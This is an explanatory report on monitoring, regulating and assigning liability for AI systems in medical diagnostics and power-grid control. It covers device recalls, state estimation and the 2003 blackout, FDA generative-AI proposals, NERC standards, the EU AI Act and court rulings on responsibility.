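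Recall counts have the same gap, because a recall happens only after somebody recognizes a problem. In the United States, a recall means that a company removes or corrects a product that violates FDA rules. For software, the correction may be an update. Three studies sorted recalls of AI devices in different ways. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at what went wrong. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) looked at the underlying causes listed in FDA data. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at the problems users and makers had reported for the recalled devices.

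| Study | Recalls | Most common categories |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 182 recalls of 60 devices, out of 950 | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109), delayed or lost function (44), physical hazards (14) |
| Chen and colleagues | 162 recalls among 878 devices | Software design (68), still under investigation (37), device design (13) |
| Ren and colleagues | 43 devices recalled, out of 903 | Problems with how people used the device (12 devices), software (11), unexpected output (10) |

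Failures tended to surface early. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route. In Ren and colleagues' data, the median time to a recall was 458 days. Some problems took much longer to fix, and 20 of the recalls in Lee and colleagues' count had been unresolved for more than three years.

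Devices without reported clinical testing had more recalls in both studies. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Poor testing is the obvious explanation, but other differences between the devices may contribute. For example, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Their products may also have more users to notice faults.

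*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that AI devices have lower rates of reported harm and recalls than other devices that took the same route to market. This may mean that they are safer, or that their failures are harder to notice. Unlike a pump that stops when it breaks, software that starts missing twice as many cancers still produces a normal-looking report for every patient.

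### Faster feedback on the grid

Grid companies get more feedback, and sooner. They can compare forecast and actual demand every five minutes, or 288 times a day, whereas the screening program has only five cancers a week to learn from. If a new data center makes the forecast 50 MW too low every afternoon, the company can detect the problem within days using a cumulative-sum chart of the errors. Control actions can be checked even sooner. If a controller's model predicts that a switching action will lower the flow on a line to 80 MW, but the meter reads 95 MW a few seconds later, either the model or the meter is wrong, and operators can start looking for the fault at once.

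The state estimator helps to find out which. It uses its best estimate of the grid's condition to calculate what each meter should read. The residual is the difference between the actual and calculated readings. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out, with meters at both ends of the first outgoing line. Ignoring losses, the power coming in must equal the power going out. The true flows are 120 MW in, and 70 MW and 50 MW out, but one meter is faulty.

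| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 120 | 124 | −4 |
| First outgoing line, near end | 90 | 78 | +12 |
| First outgoing line, far end | 70 | 78 | −8 |
| Second outgoing line | 50 | 46 | +4 |

The faulty meter has the largest residual. When the software discards that reading and repeats the calculation, the other three agree perfectly. This works only because the grid has more meters than it strictly needs. Without the far-end meter, all three residuals would be the same size, and the software could detect an error but not identify the faulty reading.

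False readings can still pass if they agree with one another. If the meters read 140, 90, 90 and 50 MW, every residual is zero, although the first outgoing line really carries 70 MW. The same is true on a grid of any size. In a simplified grid model, the readings are *z* = *Hx* plus small errors, where *x* is the grid's condition and the matrix *H* converts it into meter readings. The residuals are *z* − *Hx̂*, where *x̂* is the best estimate. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, for any false change *c*, the estimate shifts to *x̂* + *c* and the residuals become

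(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

exactly what they were before. An attacker needs control of many meters and a good model of the grid to do this. Operators can make it harder by protecting a few key meters and reading them over a separate connection.

Accurate measurements don't reveal every bad action, either. In the earlier example of two lines carrying 60 MW each, every meter shows a normal reading even though the flows break the N-1 rule. Only the software that simulates failures can detect the violation, and that software depends on the state estimate.

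### Two silent failures in August 2003

The US-Canadian task force found that on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the people responsible for the Ohio grid had neither working alarms nor a reliable state estimate. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's region, normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. Shortly after noon, the results stopped matching the measurements because the software's grid model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, corrected the model and got a good result, but forgot to turn them back on.

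Staff noticed at about 2:40 pm. By then, another line had failed, and the model didn't reflect that either. The state estimator returned to normal automatic operation at 4:04 pm, about two minutes before the cascade began. Until then, the organization could not reliably simulate the next failure, so it had little basis for warning FirstEnergy how close its grid was to collapse.

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled at 2:14 pm while processing an event. The server it ran on later failed, and the stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed as well. Technicians restarted the main server shortly after 3 pm, but the alarms still didn't work, and the technicians didn't ask the operators about them.

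Operators can't tell from silence alone whether an alarm system has stopped working or has detected no problems. Engineers can distinguish the two by sending a test alarm every minute and having a separate system alert the operators if it doesn't arrive. Monitoring for diagnostic software needs the same protection, because a chart of missed cancers also stays flat when the hospital's computers stop sending new results.

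### Records that let someone find the cause

An investigator has to determine whether a failure came from the model, its inputs or the people using it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say an incident report should include the software version, the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response and what happened next. The table applies the main items to one example from each field.

| Record | AI clears a mammogram | AI recommends turning down a power plant |
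|---|---|---|
| Input | The image, the scanner and the scanner's software version | The meter readings and state estimate at that moment |
| Version | The model and its threshold | The model, the grid map and the line ratings |
| Output | The score and the result | The recommendation and any warnings |
| Human response | Who saw the result, when, and what they decided | Whether the operator accepted, changed or refused it, and when |
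| What followed | The next screening or a biopsy | The flow on each line over the next hour |

If a woman whom the software cleared turns out to have cancer, the hospital can rerun the same version on her stored image. The same low score means the model missed the cancer, while a high score means the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in a threshold that someone changed. Rerunning a language model proves less because its answers vary, so the hospital has to save the original answer, along with any documents and tools the model used.

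The Royal College's inventory of AI products includes the current version and the year it was installed, but a year is too vague to link a rise in errors to an update. Hospitals should record the exact time of each update, because many devices receive them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received version updates.

Power companies may be poorly prepared for such an investigation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not work out afterward what information an AI system had used, how it had acted, or why. This is only one person's judgment, but it is a serious warning for an industry that hopes to give AI more to do. The EE Power opinion article *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* calls for a tamper-proof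 log of every step behind any action that changes the state of the grid.

The necessary records may also belong to another company. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organization that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A hospital may have the image and the diagnosis, while the software company has the version history and the scores. The two should agree on access before the hospital buys the software.

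### Withdrawing a failing model

Monitoring protects people only if someone can act on the results. A hospital or grid company should decide in advance which measurements will trigger a response, and give a named person the authority to suspend the system without waiting for its developer.

The right response depends on the cause. If an update made the software worse, the clinic can return to the previous version, provided it still works with the clinic's current scanners and record system. If a scanner upgrade caused the problem, the previous version may fail in the same way, and the clinic needs a new threshold or a retrained model. If the software fails only for one group, such as women with implants, the clinic can stop using it for them and keep it for everyone else.

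A fallback also has to be ready to take over from the AI system. A screening program needs enough radiologists, and a grid operator needs a simpler forecast that staff have kept running and comparing with actual demand. A forecast that nobody has maintained for two years won't account for the data centers that have opened since.

Withdrawing diagnostic software protects future patients but doesn't help those it has already cleared. In the screening example, the screening program examined about 69,000 women before the alarm sounded, and the software cleared about 65,000 of them. At one minute each, rereading those exams would take radiologists almost 1,100 hours. The screening program could instead run a repaired version of the software on the stored images and have radiologists read the ones it newly flags, starting with women whose next screening is furthest away.

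Switching off a grid controller leaves a more urgent problem, because its last actions may have used up the grid's safety margin without overloading any line. Operators should immediately simulate the loss of each component and restore any missing margin.

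## What do the rules require, and who answers for a failure?

Regulators in the United States can fine a grid company that doesn't restore a lost safety margin in time, regardless of what caused the loss. Medical regulators rely more on controlling the product, mostly before it goes on sale. The maker of diagnostic software has to satisfy the FDA, but the hospital that uses it for years afterward has few federal duties to check that it still works.

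### When US law treats software as a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's claims and advertising are the main evidence of that intent, so the same language model can be a device in one product and not in another. A company needs FDA authorization to sell the model for detecting pneumonia, but normally not to sell it as a general assistant, even if many customers type in their symptoms. Commercial chatbots therefore fall outside the FDA's oversight, as MedTech Dive reports. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet that these chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

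Congress also removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software escapes device regulation if it passes all four of these tests:

1. It doesn't analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
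3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first test, and a symptom chatbot for patients fails the third because no professional receives its advice. A tool like Penda's AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes, might pass all four in the United States if it explained its reasons well enough.

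The third test became easier to pass in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software passes the other tests. New guidance on wellness products that month also loosened some restrictions. But Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not changed how it treats AI tools that count as devices.

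The fourth test is the weak point of this exemption because it depends on whether professionals can review the advice, not on how often they catch mistakes. Physicians who used CORA, the dermatology model, had citations to check but corrected only 34% of its errors. A developer who measured how often doctors catch the software's errors before claiming the exemption would have a much better argument that they don't rely mainly on it.

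### Updates the FDA approves in advance

A company that significantly changes an authorized device normally has to submit it to the FDA again. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could retrain every few months. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes together with the device. The agency's final guidance, from August 2025, calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

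Suppose the maker of mammogram software plans to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its protocol allows the company to release a new version if sensitivity is at most one percentage point lower than the previous version's. After five updates, sensitivity could have fallen from 90% to 85% even if the company followed the protocol. The remedy is to compare each version with the one the FDA originally authorized. That takes a lot of data, because measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within one percentage point requires roughly 3,500 known cancers.

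A change plan also covers only the changes that the maker intends. It doesn't help when a clinic upgrades its scanners or starts to see younger patients. The FDA addressed that problem in draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, issued in January 2025. The draft includes advice on how to describe data, report results for different groups of patients, write labels and plan monitoring. The American Medical Association (AMA) urged the agency to finalize it, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Another group complained that the draft encouraged monitoring after launch but didn't require it. A final version couldn't fully answer that complaint, because companies don't have to follow FDA guidance if they satisfy the law in some other way.

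### A proposal for generative AI

Evaluators of conventional software test a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. For generative AI, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for that to be practical, the FDA wrote in a discussion paper, according to RAPS. The agency published the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026. On the page introducing it, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

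The central idea is to rate each function of a product on two axes. The first is what the function does, for which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Three invented tools would probably be rated as follows.

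| Tool | What it does | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes a patient's record for a cardiologist and estimates the risk of a heart attack in ten years | Non-directive | Moderate harm: the patient may go without a preventive drug, but later checkups offer more chances to notice |
| Tells a person with a sudden headache whether to go to an emergency room | Action-directing | Severe harm: a person with bleeding in the brain may stay home |
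| Orders routine blood tests from a short list, which a doctor can cancel | Action-taking with supervision | Limited harm: an unnecessary needle, or a short delay |

The blood-test agent acts more independently than the headache chatbot but is much less dangerous, which is a good reason to use two axes instead of one. A tool's position on these axes can change during use. A chatbot may begin with general facts about headaches and be telling the user what to do by the fifth message. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FDA raised this problem itself and thinks the line between informing and directing may be a continuum.

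Lenz, a medical device specialist, compares the axes with how engineers usually assess a device's risk, by combining the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, harm becomes more likely as software acts more independently, because people oversee it less. That is often true, but it assumes that oversight reduces errors, and a doctor who overrules an accurate system can add more errors than they remove. Two tools with the same level of supervision can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how many errors the supervisor catches.

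### Testing a product as if it were a trainee

The FDA is considering a "competency" evaluation, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify, to decide whether a generative product is good enough to sell. It would start with benchmarks of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behavior, communication and the ability to handle unfamiliar cases. Agents would also have to plan and carry out multistep tasks safely.

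The next step is clinical confirmation, which can range from running the product on old patient records, through shadow mode and conversations with actors who play patients, to a prospective study. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA doesn't think every product needs a prospective study, and that the agency may let independent organizations run benchmarks and hold the test data. These organizations could keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on them.

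The choice among these options matters a great deal for tools that patients use by themselves. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well members of the public would do with a chatbot. A product could pass the benchmarks, and perhaps some of the less demanding forms of confirmation, but fail when real people leave out symptoms. A study with real users seems a reasonable minimum for a tool that tells people whether to seek emergency care.

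The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterward, such as repeating the benchmarks or having clinicians review samples of the output. Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 300 test conversations. By the rule of three, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1% of conversations. At that rate, it would give about 10 dangerous answers if 1,000 people each had a conversation with it before the first monitoring results arrived, and about 10,000 if a million people did. Accepting more uncertainty before launch is much easier to defend if the agency also limits the number of early users.

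The FDA has long accepted this exchange in principle for other devices, but Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency may be becoming less reluctant. Its TEMPO pilot program lets some companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

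Many medical products will run on a language model from another company, which may not want to reveal how it built the model. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which its reviewers could consult when assessing products that use the model. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company.

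The comparison fails when the model changes, because a capsule maker sells the same capsule for years, while a model's developer may update it every few weeks. The filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the company that sells the medical product would still have to demonstrate that it is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). That company therefore needs a contract that requires notice of updates, and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the FDA has asked for comments on contracts and technical controls.

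### Objections to the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups mostly accepted the idea of rating risk but doubted the ratings would be consistent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for objective criteria and worked examples in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), because two companies might rate the same kind of tool differently.

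Aidoc's First Read, for example, drafts X-ray reports. One reviewer might classify a draft as information because the radiologist writes the final version, while another might classify it as a supervised action because the software has done the work and the radiologist only approves it. If supervised actions required far more evidence, Aidoc would have a strong incentive to argue that First Read only provides information. The Chamber also warns that sharp jumps between categories would tempt companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk.

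Its objection to the word "competency" is also sound. A certificate of competence suggests general ability, as it does for a doctor, who can usually apply their knowledge to unfamiliar cases. Kelly and colleagues' tests showed that models are less predictable, with uneven results on similar questions. The Chamber would rather have the FDA list the tasks a product can perform safely, such as gathering a history or recognizing an emergency, and state where it is unreliable.

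The Chamber is less convincing on patients. It argues that the FDA shouldn't presume a tool is riskier because patients use it, since a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. That comparison is right, but the second axis already accounts for it. When the advice and the possible harm are the same, a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice a mistake. A developer that believes its users are an exception could test whether they notice mistakes and show the FDA the results.

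Before a company can test a product, it has to decide what result would count as a pass. Lenz, a specialist in device law, points out that the FDA doesn't say how to derive that standard for software whose outputs vary. She thinks this question should come before any discussion of risk ratings, and that seems right. A clinic can require software to find 90% of cancers, but nobody has settled what share of a chatbot's answers may be dangerous.

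Covington's lawyers add that the paper doesn't explain which functions are devices, how much evidence each combination of ratings would require, or how the ratings relate to the three legal classes of device, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). They expect formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance several years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, approving the first change plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorized them.

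Doctors, hospitals and companies also disagree about who should monitor a product after launch. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules. The American Hospital Association urged the agency to update its adverse event reporting system to suit AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. An updated system would still help only with errors that someone recognizes.

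### Binding duties for grid operators

North America's reliability standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, so nobody could fine FirstEnergy for violating them. Congress changed that in 2005. NERC now writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them for the United States, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

The standards impose duties on companies and mostly leave the choice of tools to them. Three of the duties respond closely to what went wrong in Ohio:

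- The company must ensure that an assessment of the grid's present condition takes place at least every 30 minutes. In 2003, the organization that oversaw FirstEnergy's region could not reliably do this.
- It must have a separate monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning.
- It must staff its control room with operators who hold a NERC certificate.

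These rules apply whether or not the company uses AI. If a language model prepares the 30-minute assessment and leaves out a line, the company can't excuse itself by citing the model's test scores. A company that let a learned controller run its plants would still need certified people on duty, and they would have to act if the grid exceeded its limits.

But none of these three duties sets an acceptable error rate for a learned model, or requires anyone to measure one before a control room relies on it. NERC discusses such matters in its paper on AI in control rooms, but that paper is only advisory. NERC's cybersecurity standards are binding, and require companies to control access to important systems and keep track of changes to them. These measures could reveal that someone had secretly replaced a model, but not that a model had become less accurate because the grid had changed.

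In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published more specific joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit over simpler tools, assign responsibility for it, and make sure people can oversee it and take over. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

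The agencies also recommend designs that send data from the control system to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that system. Such designs work for forecasting and explaining alarms, but not for active control, which requires the AI to send commands to the equipment. The guidance is voluntary, but a company that follows it closely will keep AI in an advisory role, at least for now.

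NERC's standards cover the high-voltage grid, and state regulators oversee most of the local networks that deliver power to homes. New York issued an order in September 2026 on utilities' AI reports. A regulator can learn from such reports which utilities depend on AI and for what, which outage records could not show. The reports don't set how accurate a tool must be, and a utility that doesn't measure its tools' errors will have little to report about them.

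### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers both fields. It imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which can include both diagnostic software and grid software, though for different reasons.

| | Diagnostic software | AI safety component in electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | It is a medical device that needs certification from an outside body | The Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure |
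| Who checks it before sale | An independent certification company | Usually the provider itself |
| When the duties begin | August 2, 2028 | December 2, 2027 |

The duties are nearly the same in both fields. Providers have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical records, design the system to log events automatically, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, and under the Act those people should be aware of automation bias. A hospital or grid company that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

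The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number, and it leaves the details largely to technical standards. The duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The delay lets companies build to definite standards, but in the meantime hospitals and grid companies are choosing systems that they may keep for a decade. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt from most of them unless their design later changes significantly.

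The delay matters less in medicine, where older law already requires most diagnostic software to pass an outside review. Vara's certificate for reporting normal mammograms was issued under that law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed applying the AI Act's requirements to medical devices only indirectly, through medical device law. Device companies had complained about having to satisfy two sets of rules for one product. Whether patients would lose any protection depends on how many of the AI Act's requirements are eventually added to the device rules.

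For electricity, it is hard to tell which systems count as safety components. The Act's preamble describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A safety filter that blocks overloads seems to fit. The learned controller whose actions it blocks may not, since its job is to run the grid, but it would be odd if the law required more evidence for the filter than for the controller that makes it necessary. The Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, which would cover the controller. A demand forecast fits the definition less well, although a bad one on the hottest day of the year could leave a city short of power.

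Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and since June 2025 stricter rules have required manufacturers to collect data on how their devices perform after sale. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. It has also run a program, AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through difficult cases together before deciding what evidence to require. This is slower than publishing a rule, but it exposes problems while few patients depend on the rule.

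### Who answers when a patient is harmed?

Provider groups told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth group ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in who is held responsible. The AMA has said that it wants to limit doctors' liability for AI errors, and that worry about liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI (AMA).

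The FDA can decide what a manufacturer must do before and after a sale, but not who compensates an injured patient, which is mostly a matter for state courts. A patient can sue a doctor for failing to act as a reasonably careful doctor would, or a manufacturer over a defective product or an inadequate warning. Under a common rule for drugs and devices, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor has met its duty to warn the patient. A developer can build on that rule by arguing that its software only advised and that the doctor, who knew the software's limits, made the decision.

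FDA clearance doesn't usually block state claims against a device's developer. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state claims over a device that reached the market as substantially equivalent to an older one, and nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list took that route. The Court did block state claims in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but that device had gone through the FDA's most demanding review.

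Under the decision-support exemption, software is exempt from FDA review if a doctor can check the basis for its advice. The same fact helps the developer blame the doctor when the advice is wrong. The doctor is then the only legal safeguard, though no one has measured how well that safeguard works. If most doctors would have missed the same error, holding one of them responsible seems unfair and won't prevent similar errors.

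In a November 2026 brief, the AMA took a more balanced position than the groups that lobbied the FDA. The brief assigned distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organizations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA objects to making doctors responsible for preventing harm from AI when they don't control how others build and install it. A workable version of this principle would assign responsibility for each failure to whoever could most easily have prevented it.

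| Failure | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Software misses cancers in women with breast implants, and its maker never tested it on them or said so | The developer |
| A hospital uses a head-scan tool for adults on children | The hospital |
| A doctor dismisses a lump because software cleared last month's mammogram | The doctor |
| A scanner upgrade lowers sensitivity, and nobody compares results before and after | The hospital and the developer, depending on what they agreed |

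The last case will probably cause the most disputes. Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well over time, but in her experience don't always do so. She also expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly. The developer knows the model, and the hospital has the patients and the scanner, so neither can detect the problem alone. If the law made developers pay for every failure, hospitals would have less reason to look for failures.

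Patients also have trouble proving their claims, since the developer usually holds some of the records they need. A new EU directive addresses this for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A developer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

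### Who answers for a blackout?

A grid company answers to its regulator for meeting the standards, but often not to the people who lose power. Many US states let utilities limit their liability for outages to cases of gross negligence, and even gross negligence may not be enough to make them liable. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that the utility Con Edison owed nothing to a 77-year-old tenant who fell on dark stairs during New York City's 1977 blackout, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting there. The court feared that the utility would otherwise face claims from millions of people.

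The same reasoning would apply if AI caused the outage. The grid company could try to recover money from the software's vendor, but software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes, and a large blackout can cost billions of dollars. Customers would bear most of the loss. The company's main financial penalty for trusting a bad tool would then be a regulator's fine, which is small compared with the harm.

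### Approval before use, or responsibility for results

Approval before use can stop a bad product before it harms anyone, which no fine or lawsuit can do. However, approval covers only a particular version of a product for a particular purpose. It misses general chatbots not sold as medical devices, exempt advisory software whose errors doctors rarely catch, and authorized models that get worse at one hospital.

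Making the grid company responsible covers every tool and every use, including ones that regulators have never heard of. The company can also be held responsible before an outage happens. In the example of two lines that carry 60 MW each, the operator is breaching the N-1 rule before any customer loses power, and an auditor could find the breach in the records. Medicine has no close equivalent. Few hospitals in the United States have to show anyone how many cancers their software missed last year.

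The grid approach fails where the standards don't describe the danger. Spain's operators had a defense plan that worked as designed, but it didn't address a rapid rise in voltage. A learned controller could likewise meet every written limit for years and then respond badly to a storm unlike any in its training. A vendor can sell such a controller to a US grid company without anything like FDA authorization, so the buyer has to judge the evidence alone, perhaps without access to the training data or an independent simulator.
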